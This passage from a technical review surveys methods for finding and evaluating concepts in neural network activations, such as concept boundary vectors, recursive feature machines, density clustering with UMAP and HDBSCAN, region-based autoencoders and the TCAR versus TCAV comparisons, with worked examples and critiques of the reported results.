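The problem also affects classifiers trained on labels. Suppose c is the probability that a photograph shows stripes, computed from a raw score s. The gradient of c is c(1 − c) times the gradient of s. When c is 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, so the Concept Gradient is about 1,000 times larger than it would be with s as the concept. Using the raw score avoids this cause of instability, although the score can have peaks of its own.

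Small errors in the network's gradient also grow where the gradient of c₁ is small. In the test with sines, the gradient of c₁ is 0.92 in the middle of the range and about 0.05 at its edge. If the network's gradient is off by 0.01, the estimated effect is off by 0.01 in the middle but by 0.2 at the edge, which is almost as large as the true effect. The inputs stop at 1.65, and the gradient of c₁ would reach zero at 1.71.

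Dividing by the squared norm made little difference to the rankings on the bird photographs, so extreme values seem to have been rare or harmless there. Bai and colleagues also tried averaging the Concept Gradient over eight slightly noisy copies of each input, but this didn't help consistently. For a single image, it would be sensible to report |∇c| with the result and to distrust the result when |∇c| is unusually small.

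Even a stable gradient measures only the effect of small changes. To find out how the prediction would change if the tiger lost its stripes altogether, we would have to make that change and rerun the network, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Vectors from the boundary between two concepts

A vector that changes from point to point is awkward for some uses, such as sorting images by a concept or comparing two concepts by their angle. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, returns to a single vector but derives it from the shape of the boundary. The method compares two concepts, such as the digits 0 and 6, and works as follows:

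1. Find each point of one concept that is the nearest such point to some point of the other, and do the same in reverse. These are the boundary points.
2. Pair each boundary point with its nearest neighbour in the other concept.
3. For each pair, take the vector from the negative point to the positive one and rescale it to length one.
4. Fit a single vector that is as similar as possible to all of these.

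If the fitted vector must have length one, the best choice is the average of the pair vectors, rescaled to that length. Points far from the boundary don't affect it, whereas a difference of means weights every point equally.

Walker assumes that a hyperplane separates the two concepts and that each concept is homogeneous enough for one vector to describe it. Stripes in the four-animal example violate both assumptions. Each striped animal is equally close to both unstriped ones, so the pair vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. The method can still give a vector from lion to tiger, or from cow to zebra, if the user already knows that stripes come in two clusters and treats each cluster separately.

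Walker tested the vectors on a small network trained on MNIST, with the ten digits as concepts and a 64-dimensional latent space. For almost every pair of digits, moving along the boundary vector raised the output for the target digit faster than moving along a CAV. This comparison doesn't divide by the vector's length, so a longer vector would have an advantage. But for one pair, 0 and 2, Walker also measured how far the latent point had to move before the predicted digit changed, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. That distance was shorter along the boundary vector than along the CAV.

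The boundary vectors also added up more consistently than CAVs did. The vector from one digit to a second plus the vector from the second to a third usually resembled the vector from the first to the third. However, this is weak evidence that the vectors capture meaning. Before rescaling, differences of means add up exactly for any data, because the middle digit's mean cancels.

The ten digits are the network's output classes, so these tests don't cover concepts it wasn't trained to separate. Running time is another limitation, since comparing every positive point with every negative one takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples. In a vision transformer (an image model built from attention layers), the number of boundary pairs fell in later layers, which left fewer vectors to average.

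### Directions from a kernel predictor

Opposite gradients cancel when we average them, so we instead average a quantity that doesn't depend on their sign. The outer product of a gradient (a, b) with itself is the matrix with rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²), which stays the same if both a and b change sign. Averaging these matrices over the examples gives the average gradient outer product, M. For a direction v of length one, vᵀMv is the average squared rate at which the predictor changes along v. The predictor is therefore most sensitive along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue.

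Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) use this matrix to improve a kernel predictor. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply them to concepts in language models, with the kernel

κ(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L),

where L sets the width. At first M is the identity matrix, so the square root is the ordinary distance. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It fits a weighted sum of similarities to the concept labels by least squares, and it replaces M with the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor. The new M changes the distances used in the next round. If M has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal, for instance, a difference in the first coordinate counts 20 times as much as an equal one in the second. After a few rounds, the top eigenvectors of M become the concept vectors.

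The matrix predates the method, and *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to statistical work from 1989. The paper also lists recent uses of RFMs, including monitoring language models and making predictions from tabular data.

For the four animals, we can compute M by hand with the concept density as the predictor. The gradients at the tiger and the zebra are ±(0.117, 0.117), and those at the lion and the cow are ±(0.117, −0.117). The outer products of the first pair have 0.0137 in every position. Those of the second pair have 0.0137 on the diagonal and −0.0137 elsewhere. The four outer products average to 0.0137 times the identity matrix, so the predictor is equally sensitive in every direction. More rounds wouldn't help, because multiplying the identity by a number changes only the scale of the distances.

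This result is still informative. If the square of animals lay in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, M would have two equal eigenvalues above zero, and all the others would be zero. The top two eigenvectors would identify the plane that matters for stripes, and a non-linear classifier could then find the two clusters within it. Beaglehole and colleagues note more generally that a concept may depend on a subspace, for which M supplies several vectors. To detect a concept, they project the latent points onto these vectors and train a second predictor on the projections from all layers, though this predictor would fail on the animals if it were linear.

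The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, since v and −v are equally valid. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes the projections correlate positively with the concept labels. This works for a concept that mostly increases in one direction. For the four animals, the correlation is zero in every direction, so it can't determine the sign.

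Concepts in language models often seem closer to linear than this. Beaglehole and colleagues tested detectors of hallucinated answers on Llama 3.1 8B. With the best single layer, RFM was right 91.6% of the time, linear regression 92.0% and logistic regression 92.8%. When they applied the same directions to a broader set of hallucinations, RFM did best, with 82.0% compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. Results for other concepts were mixed. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, RFM reached 0.85 for harmful content in a larger Llama model, and linear regression reached 0.67. For toxic content in the 8B model, linear regression scored 0.65 and RFM scored 0.57.

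The matrix M comes from a predictor of the concept and doesn't involve the network's output, so to measure influence, researchers still have to combine the vectors with the output's gradient or add them to the activations. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) added vectors for 512 concepts to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of concepts they could induce ranged from 27% to 61%, depending on which of the prompt's last four tokens supplied the activations for fitting the RFM. Choosing the token separately for each layer raised it to 78%. The other extraction methods they tried, including differences of means, showed a similar pattern, so a vector may have no effect because of the token researchers chose rather than how the model represents the concept.

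## Finding concept clusters without labelled examples

The methods described so far require the user to choose a concept and collect examples of it. Another approach is to pass unlabelled inputs through the network, look for structure among their latent points, and then work out what each part means. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test.

These methods usually treat an input as a set of latent points. A convolutional layer in an image classifier gives one point for each location in the picture, and a language model gives one for each token.

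### A linear subspace for each cluster

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent each concept as a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect latent points from many images.
2. Write each point as a weighted sum of as few other points as possible. Points in the same subspace can do this for each other, so the weights link them.
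3. Divide the resulting graph of links into clusters.
4. Find the main directions of variation within each cluster, using principal component analysis (PCA). These directions are the axes of the concept's subspace.

The second step can link points that are far apart. In the square of four animals, the tiger at (1, 1) is −1 times the zebra at (−1, −1), so we can write one striped animal in terms of another. Lions and cows all lie on a different line through the origin, so we can't write a striped animal in terms of them. MCD would find these two lines, one for the striped animals and one for the others, without any labels.

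This success depends on tigers and zebras being exactly opposite each other. If we add 3 to every animal's first coordinate, the four species lie on four different lines through the origin, and stripes split into two concepts. Opposite points also can't occur in a layer that ends with a ReLU, such as the last hidden layer of a ResNet, because its outputs are never negative.

Once it has the subspaces, MCD splits each latent point into one part per concept, plus a remainder h⊥ that is perpendicular to all of them. If only a linear output layer follows, with weights w for some class, then

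w · h = w · h¹ + w · h² + … + w · h⊥.

Each term is the relevance of one concept, and the terms add up to the class output, apart from a constant. For a photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to represent windows and livery, more livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two concepts contributed most.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that linear subspaces are the right definition of a concept in the last hidden layer because they are the most general structure that a linear output layer can separate. A linear layer can't make use of curvature, but the sum above holds however we divide h into parts, because w · (a + b) = w · a + w · b. It would hold equally well for random subspaces or ones that don't pass through the origin. The argument also barely applies to concepts that cut across classes, such as stripes, since the output layer never has to separate them. It doesn't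 apply to earlier layers, where Vielhaben and colleagues themselves suggest exploring non-linear concepts.

A subspace can also contain more than the concept we name it after. Suppose an output for "big cat" equals the first coordinate. A tiger at (1.2, 0.8) is 1 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1), so the stripes line contributes 1 to its output of 1.2. The same line contributes −1 for the zebra, so it contains the difference between tigers and zebras as well as what they have in common.

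To decide how many concepts to use, MCD measures how much of the class's weight vector they cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²,

where w⊥ is the part of w outside all the subspaces. In their main tests, Vielhaben and colleagues used enough concepts to reach η = 0.5. This is only impressive if the subspaces are small. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, random subspaces with 1,024 dimensions in total would also cover half on average.

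The paper that introduced multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) provides better evidence by painting over the image areas assigned to each concept, starting with the most relevant concept. For methods that produce orthogonal concepts, a ResNet's accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed, so those methods had found only one relevant concept. Of the methods that found several, MCD found the concepts whose removal reduced accuracy most steeply.

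### Density clusters of any shape

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) drops the linear assumption and defines a concept as a manifold of any shape, represented by the latent points that lie on it. Its method, Non-Linear Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (NLMCD), looks for dense groups of points surrounded by sparser space, much as concept smoothness does for labelled examples.

Density is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, so the method first reduces the points to 50 dimensions with an algorithm called UMAP. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours (30 here) and then arranges the points in the smaller space so that linked points stay close together.

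A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds the clusters. It starts by replacing the distance between two points a and b with

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)),

where core(a) is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour. For two points 0.2 apart in a dense area, both with a core distance of 0.3, the new distance is 0.3. If one of them is a stray point with a core distance of 1.1, the new distance is 1.1. Sparse points therefore move away from everything else.

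HDBSCAN then joins all the points into a tree with the shortest possible total length and removes the links one at a time, starting with the longest. A removal that leaves at least 50 points on each side creates two new clusters. Otherwise, the smaller side drops out of the cluster. NLMCD uses the clusters that never split again as its concepts and treats all points outside them as noise. This choice favours many small clusters over a few large ones.

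Finally, the method gives each point a soft membership in every cluster, based on two scores. D compares the point's distances to the densest points of each cluster. O measures how soon the point would join the cluster as the required density is lowered. The method multiplies √D by O², rescales the results to sum to one across clusters, and multiplies them by the probability that the point belongs to some cluster.

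Suppose a token's nearest dense points are at distance 1 in cluster A and 3 in cluster B. Its values of D are the normalized inverse distances, 0.75 and 0.25. If O is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the products √D × O² are 0.554 and 0.080, which rescale to 0.87 and 0.13. If the token has a 70% probability of belonging to any cluster, its final memberships are 0.61 and 0.09, and the remaining 0.30 is the probability that it is noise.

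### Clusters in image and language models

Vielhaben and colleagues applied NLMCD to four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. They used 315,770 latent points per layer, from a quarter of the ImageNet training images. In one self-supervised network, many clusters in the first layer corresponded to colours, those in the sixth to textures, and those in the eleventh to more abstract things. Two of the networks had a cluster for zebra stripes in the sixth layer, which is narrower than the concept "stripes".

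In layer 11, the network trained on class labels arranged its clusters less meaningfully than the other three networks, which kept different dogs near each other, for example. The paper suggests that a classifier may benefit from pushing similar things apart to avoid confusing them. If so, a concept that covers several classes is especially likely to be scattered in an ordinary classifier.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) applied the method to nine language-model checkpoints (saved versions of models), including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They took 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences and clustered them separately in every layer. Llama's instruction-tuned version had 9,398 clusters across its 32 layers, or about 290 per layer. A language model examined the clusters' tokens and labelled 46% of the clusters as semantic, 45% as syntactic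 and 9% as mixed.

Median coverage, the share of tokens that HDBSCAN places in a cluster, was 0.447. Coverage fell from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in later ones. Median cluster validity was 0.274, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares the density within clusters to the density between them. In vision models, coverage is typically about 0.2 and validity about 0.5, so the language clusters include more of the points but have less distinct boundaries.

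Specht and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the semantic richness of language, but repetition may also contribute. Commas and common words such as "the" occur thousands of times in 100,000 tokens, and in early layers a token's latent point depends mostly on the token itself, so dense clusters form easily.

Translated sentences give some evidence that the clusters also reflect meaning. Specht and colleagues clustered English and Mandarin text together and measured how much cluster membership each sentence shared with its translation. In Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 0.245 for translations and 0.196 for randomly paired sentences. In GPT-2, which was mostly trained on English, the values were 0.141 and 0.140. The random pairs provide a necessary baseline because some clusters are active in almost every sentence.

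### Discarded tokens and distorted distances

At the median coverage, HDBSCAN discards 55% of the tokens. Some may have no clear concept, but others belong to concepts that are too rare in the sample to form a cluster. A cluster needs at least 50 of the 100,000 tokens. A word that appears once in every 5,000 tokens provides only 20 points, which can't form a cluster however close together they are. The same applies to a rare part of a common concept. More data would help, but HDBSCAN becomes too slow on larger samples.

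Reducing the data to 50 dimensions with UMAP weakens the differences in density that HDBSCAN relies on, because UMAP adjusts to the local spacing of the points. UMAP can also split one group or merge two.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that, in the network trained on class labels, distances in the reduced space matched the original ones much less closely from the eighth layer on. Cluster validity was high in these layers, but runs with different random starting points gave less consistent clusters. Clusters can therefore look well separated in the reduced space without being reliable. For most of the networks, two runs had an alignment score, described below, of about 0.84 in late layers.

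Specht and colleagues measured distortion by comparing the distances between 20,000 pairs of tokens before and after the reduction. The typical error was 10–12 times the average original distance in early layers and 3–4 times in later ones. These figures mix distortion with a change of scale. If UMAP had enlarged every distance fivefold, the error would be at least 4 times the average original distance, but the clusters would be the same. A better test would first put both sets of distances on the same scale, or check whether a classifier can recognise each cluster in the original latent space.

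### Comparing two sets of clusters

Both studies used the clusters mainly to compare layers and models. A cluster in one layer has no fixed counterpart in another, so their concept-based alignment (CBA) score compares pairs of tokens instead. For a pair of tokens in one layer, let

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between their memberships).

CBA is one minus the average difference between the two layers' similarities, taken over all pairs of tokens.

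For example, suppose two layers each have two clusters, and we compare three tokens:

| Token | Memberships in layer 1 | Memberships in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Tuesday | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| because | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In layer 1, Monday and Tuesday have a similarity of 1, and the other two pairs have 0. In layer 2, the similarities are 0.6 for Monday and Tuesday, 0.1 for Monday and "because", and 0.5 for Tuesday and "because". The differences between the layers are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.33, so the CBA score is 0.67. Swapping the two columns of a layer wouldn't change the score, so the clusters don't need to be in matching order.

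Noise tokens, which have no membership in any cluster, have identical rows of zeros, so the similarity between any two of them is 1, as if they shared a concept. More generally, two tokens that belong to different clusters with memberships a and b have a similarity of 1 − (a + b)/2, which rises as the memberships weaken. CBA therefore partly measures whether the same tokens are hard to cluster in both layers.

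The effect could be large. With 300 clusters of equal size and no noise, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.99, because almost every pair of tokens would be in different clusters both times. But when Specht and colleagues compared the last two training stages of one model, which should be very similar, most layers scored only 0.85–0.86. Values that low must come from partial memberships or very uneven clusters.

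Absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, but comparing them can still show which layers are most alike. To check this, Specht and colleagues assumed that each layer should be most similar to its neighbours. They measured how many standard deviations the better-matching neighbour's score was above that layer's average, and compared CBA with three alternatives. Two of these are versions of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares layers by the similarities between all their latent points, without forming clusters.

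| Method | Neighbour z | Share of layers whose best match is a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CBA with NLMCD clusters | 2.52 | 0.997 |
| PCA with 512 components | 1.87 | 0.983 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 1.71 | 1.000 |
| CKA, linear | 1.29 | 0.978 |

All four methods almost always picked a neighbour, but CBA made the neighbours stand out most. This shows that CBA is sensitive to changes between layers, but not that its clusters are the network's concepts, since any fine-grained description that changes steadily from layer to layer could do well.

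The comparison also leaves out simpler clustering methods. The vision study included k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and so favours round clusters. For ordinary image tokens, the share of layers whose best match was a neighbour averaged 0.95 with NLMCD and 0.90 with k-means. For the token that summarises the whole image, it averaged 0.90 with NLMCD and 0.73 with k-means. Allowing clusters of any shape seems to help, but much of the advantage over PCA for ordinary tokens comes from clustering alone.

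### Mixtures of local regions

NLMCD makes few assumptions about shape, but it leaves many points out. Another option is to cover the whole latent space with simple regions. *From Directions to Regions* does this with a mixture of factor analysers, which describes a latent point in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which its points vary, and z gives the position along them. Each region is a Gaussian cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in the others. A curved concept needs several such clouds, much as short straight pieces can approximate a curve.

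Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed latent points as probable as possible. The researchers fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to 100 million latent points from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 1,000 times as many points as the NLMCD study, so rare concepts are more likely to appear.

A new point gets a probability for each region, and these probabilities always sum to one, so even a very unusual token is assigned to the regions instead of being treated as noise. As with concept density, a user would have to check the total probability density to notice that a point is far from all the regions.

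Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. In the film region, one direction promoted words about fantasy and another promoted words about television.

The paper compares these regions with sparse autoencoders, which often need many directions to represent each latent point. The mixture usually needs just two parts, the centre of a region and an offset from it. Weighted by size, 96% of the mixture's parts were interpretable, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. The size of this gap is uncertain because the tests differed. For an autoencoder feature, a language model judged whether an existing description fitted the context. For an offset in the mixture, people judged whether the nearest points in the region shared a concept that distant points lacked.

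Tests using the same procedure for both methods tried to change the model's answer by finding and replacing the parts of the activations that hold certain information, such as the continent a place is in. The mixture beat the autoencoders on all eight combinations of task and model. For continents in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7% and the autoencoders 71.7%. Using only the centres of the regions worked just as well for continents, but lowered the score on a multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%. Knowing which cluster a point belongs to is therefore enough for some information but not all.

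### Autoencoders based on distance

A sparse autoencoder can also use distances to determine when a feature is active. In an ordinary one, a feature is active when w · h + b > 0, so it covers everything on one side of a hyperplane. Such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a hyperplane separates that concept from everything else.

This works for each of the four animals, since a line can cut off any corner of the square. But suppose we add horses at the origin. If a feature covers horses, then w · h + b is positive at the origin, so b > 0. The expression is then also positive at one or both ends of each diagonal, so the feature must cover at least two of the other species.

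Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compare what different designs assume:

| Design | Where a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a hyperplane | a hyperplane separates each one from the rest |
| TopK | in a set of cones from the origin | they differ in direction and need equally many features |
| SpaDE | near a learned prototype | distance separates them |

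SpaDE, their own design, measures the squared distance from a point to every prototype and multiplies it by −λ. It then applies a function called sparsemax, which subtracts the same number from every value and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the results sum to one. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, the features are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With a prototype on each of the five animals, every animal would activate only its own feature.

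Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in a plane, some near the origin. For a cluster that no line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best feature scored 1. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best-matching feature for each of the ten classes tested, and some matched their class perfectly, including those for French horns and petrol pumps.

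The method can also divide clusters too finely. In the artificial data, its features split one cluster in two. The study focused on concepts that exclude each other, such as object classes, so it gives less evidence about concepts that overlap.

### Joining clusters into a concept

A concept that people can name often corresponds to several of these clusters. In one layer of a fine-tuned Llama model, Specht and colleagues found separate clusters labelled "definite article" and "sentence initial the". *From Directions to Regions* compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. A language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

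Joining nearby clusters would work for emotions but not for stripes. In the square of animals, the tiger is at distance 2 from the lion and the cow, but 2.83 from the zebra. Any method that joins the closest clusters first would combine a striped animal with an unstriped one. Moving up HDBSCAN's tree has the same problem.

Bhalla and colleagues instead group features based on which ones are active together. They found that sparse autoencoders often split a curved concept among many features, each covering a small part of it. Features for "hot" and "cold" might never be active on the same token, although both describe temperature. The researchers therefore fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pair of features a positive coupling if they tend to occur together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. They then group features with strong couplings of either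 sign. On artificial data, the groups matched the curves used to generate the data. The researchers also showed that grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as earlier work did, can miss such curves.

This wouldn't find stripes either. If each species has its own feature and all are equally common, the features in every pair exclude each other equally strongly. The method could group the four features together, perhaps as "animal", but the coupling between tiger and zebra is the same as the one between tiger and lion. Without further information, the method can't favour "striped" over "lives on the savannah" or "is a big cat", which also divide the four species into pairs.

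That information has to come from a person, a set of labels or another model. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses labels, but matches each concept only to the cluster with the highest F1 score on validation data. If striped animals are split evenly between two clusters that contain nothing else, each cluster misses half of them and has an F1 score of 0.67. The two clusters together would score 1. A low score for the best cluster might therefore mean that the concept is split across several clusters rather than missing from the network.

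Language models can reduce the work by describing the clusters. Specht and colleagues gave a labelling model up to 20 common tokens from each cluster, four example contexts and the most likely next tokens, and asked it for a name of two to six words. The names can be vague, and several clusters in the last layer were named "common English words". Specht and colleagues treat the names as hypotheses and don't use them to form the clusters.

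In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), four people rated explanations based on clusters of words or sentences. They generally found the clusters helpful for understanding a prediction, but gave mixed ratings to ChatGPT's descriptions of the clusters, which helped mainly when the prediction was correct. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) instead presents an interactive map that lets people explore the features themselves, from broad groups to narrow ones.

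Once a user has chosen the clusters that make up a concept, the members of those clusters can serve as positive examples for fitting a concept region. Fitting the region in the original latent space avoids relying on UMAP's distances, and the region can then classify tokens that HDBSCAN discarded. However, the region will be wrong wherever the user's selection is incomplete. If the user picks the cluster for zebras but overlooks the one for tigers, tigers become negative examples, and accuracy on held-out examples could still be perfect because their labels come from the same selection.

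## How concept regions performed in tests

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared concept regions with CAVs on three networks. They measured how accurately each method recognises a concept in new examples and whether TCAR and TCAV scores agree with human labels. They also checked whether the regions' input maps look sensible. Other researchers have since repeated the accuracy comparison on another network and measured how much the results vary with the choice of negative examples.

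### The three tasks

| Task | Input | Classes | Concepts | Dimensions of last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 greyscale images | 10 digits | 4 | 5 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 187 measurements of one beat | normal, abnormal | 4 | 32 |
| Birds (CUB) | photographs | 200 species | 112 | 2,048 |

The digit concepts are loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. The heartbeat concepts are four kinds of abnormal beat: premature ventricular, supraventricular, fusion and "unknown". The bird concepts are visual attributes such as wing colour.

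For each concept and layer, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted a classifier to 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data and measured its accuracy on a balanced set of 100 examples from the test data. For digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with new samples. They had used the test data to decide when to stop training the networks, but this should affect both methods alike.

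The tests used concepts with an unambiguous link to the classes. For digits, the class alone decides the concept label, so every 2 counts as having a loop, even though many people write it without one. A digit concept is therefore a group of classes, which the network already has to tell apart. There are effectively only three digit concepts, because vertical line and curvature are exact opposites, with 1, 4 and 7 labeled as having a vertical line and the other seven digits as having curvature.

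### Accuracy across layers

The kernel classifier was more accurate than the linear one, and the gap was largest in the last layers. Its accuracy generally rose with depth, while linear accuracy often fell where the layers narrowed. On the bird images, the concept regions reached 93% in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3.

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the pattern with Cover's theorem, by which a hyperplane can separate fewer labellings of the same points in fewer dimensions. This is plausible for the digit network, whose layers shrink from 2,304 dimensions to 512, 10 and 5. It can't be the full explanation for the birds, because a hyperplane can easily separate 400 examples in 2,048 dimensions, so a linear classifier that does badly there has failed to generalise from those examples.

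The fitting procedures also differed. The SVC's default kernel width adapts to the scale of the data, but the linear classifier used stochastic gradient descent, which works poorly when some activations are much larger than others. Crabbé and van der Schaar don't mention standardizing the activations, so part of the gap may come from the fitting procedure instead of the shape of the boundary.

A repeat of the bird experiment with a ResNet-50 again used the last hidden layer. Regions averaged 89% and linear classifiers 87%, each with a margin of one percentage point. The gap was smaller than with Inception-v3, although the birds, the concepts and the number of dimensions (2,048) were the same. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine the gap.

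Crabbé and van der Schaar used a permutation test to check whether the classifiers beat chance. The test shuffles the concept labels, refits the classifier and counts how often a shuffled version does at least as well as the real one. If this happens k times in n shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). They used 100 shuffles per concept for digits and heartbeats, but only 25 for birds because the test was slow. With 25 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/26, or about 0.038, and it rises to 0.077 if one shuffled version does at least as well as the real classifier, so a bird classifier could pass at the 0.05 level only by beating all 25.

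All the classifiers passed except some for bird concepts in two earlier layers of Inception-v3, Mixed5d and Mixed6e. In the standard version of the network, these layers have 352,800 and 221,952 dimensions, which makes overfitting likely with only 400 examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that difficult concepts become recognisable only deeper in a network. The test is also lenient, since about four of the 112 concepts would pass by luck even if a layer contained no information about any of them.

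### Agreement with human labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar next computed the TCAR and TCAV scores for every pair of class and concept, using the last hidden layer. They compared the scores with the share of the class's test examples that show the concept according to human labels. The table gives the correlation between each score and this share:

| Task | Pairs | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
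| Heartbeats | 8 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 22,400 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores looked clearly wrong. They linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black, and missed the curvature of the digit 2.

However, this comparison favours TCAR because the human labels record presence, which is what TCAR estimates. With a perfect region, the TCAR score would equal the true share for every pair. Even a poor region could reach a correlation of 1. Suppose a region has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.3 in every class. If p is the true share, the TCAR score is

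0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

This is a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the region misclassifies 30% of the images. Apart from sampling noise, the correlation falls only when the error rates differ between classes.

TCAV estimates a concept's influence on the network's output, so a correct TCAV score can differ from the labels. For example, if only a two-class linear output layer follows the chosen layer in the heartbeat test, the gradient of the "abnormal" output points in the same direction for every heartbeat. The sensitivity to a concept then has the same sign for every heartbeat, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

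Suppose the network correctly treats all four kinds of abnormal beat as evidence for "abnormal". The ideal TCAV scores are then 1 for all four concepts in the abnormal class and 0 in the normal class. The true shares of the four kinds in the abnormal class are much less even, because fusion beats are rare. If the shares were 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, the ideal scores would correlate with them at 0.75. The correlation of 0.74 that Crabbé and van der Schaar report could therefore come from TCAV scores that were correct for every pair of concept and class.

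"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework for Concept-Based Explanations" criticises TCAV for not reflecting the rarity of fusion beats, but TCAV isn't meant to do that. The yellow-winged crow example is a better criticism, since yellow wings should hardly make a bird more likely to be a crow. The correlations are good evidence that regions recognise these concepts in new inputs, but they don't show that TCAR describes a concept's influence better than TCAV does.

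### Maps of the input

To test the input maps, Crabbé and van der Schaar applied Integrated Gradients to the concept densities. They used the whole test set for digits and heartbeats, but only six concepts and 600 photographs for birds, because storing every map would have taken too much memory. They wanted the concept maps to differ from the ordinary maps for the class output, and the maps for two concepts to be correlated only if people would identify those concepts from similar features.

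The concept maps correlated only weakly with the ordinary maps, with absolute correlations below 0.25 on all three tasks. Most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated, but the maps for loop and curvature had a correlation of 0.71, and those for striped and solid backs had a correlation of −0.86.

Maps of random noise would also correlate weakly with ordinary maps, so that result is less informative than the link between loop and curvature. But this link follows largely from the labels. If the ten digits are equally common, the two labels have a correlation of 0.65, and regions fitted to such similar sets of examples should produce similar maps.

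Neither test checks whether the maps highlight the right pixels. Some maps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the bird's breast, and Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that examples with the breast outlined might help. They already had outlines of the whole birds, so they could have measured how much of each map fell on the bird.

They also used concept densities to interpret a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own unnamed concepts during training. On MNIST, it learned five concepts. One had a correlation of 0.71 with the density for vertical lines, and another had the same correlation with the density for horizontal lines. A third had a correlation of 0.57 with loops but −0.63 with horizontal lines, so "no horizontal line" would describe it at least as well as "loop". The other two had no correlation stronger than 0.33, in either direction, with any of the four concepts.

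### Altered images

In a robustness test, Crabbé and van der Schaar made small changes to the digit images, at most 0.1 per pixel, chosen to shift the network's prediction as much as possible. The correlation between TCAR scores and the true shares fell from 0.99 to 0.97 when they altered half the test images, and to 0.90 when they altered all of them.

Cutting out each bird and placing it on a random scene lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.82, still well above TCAV's 0.52 on the original photographs. The network and the regions had been fitted to photographs with the original backgrounds, so the small drop is reasonable evidence that the regions depend mostly on the birds.

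The digit test is less demanding than it sounds, because the changes targeted the predicted class. Someone trying to mislead a user about a concept would choose changes that move images across the region's boundary. The correlation can also miss errors that affect all classes equally. For example, the correlation would stay at 1 if the changes lowered the hit rate from 0.95 to 0.70 and raised the false alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.30 in every class. The region's accuracy on altered images would be a clearer measure.

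### Text and medical records

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested concept regions on a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For the concept "positive adjective", they used 90 sentences containing such adjectives as positive examples and 90 sentences from a collection of poems as negative ones. The region classified 87% of 60 held-out sentences correctly.

With so few sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 93%. The negative examples are a bigger problem, because the classifier could have learned to distinguish poems from other text. Taking the negative sentences from the same source as the positive ones would have avoided this. The test also didn't include a linear classifier for comparison.

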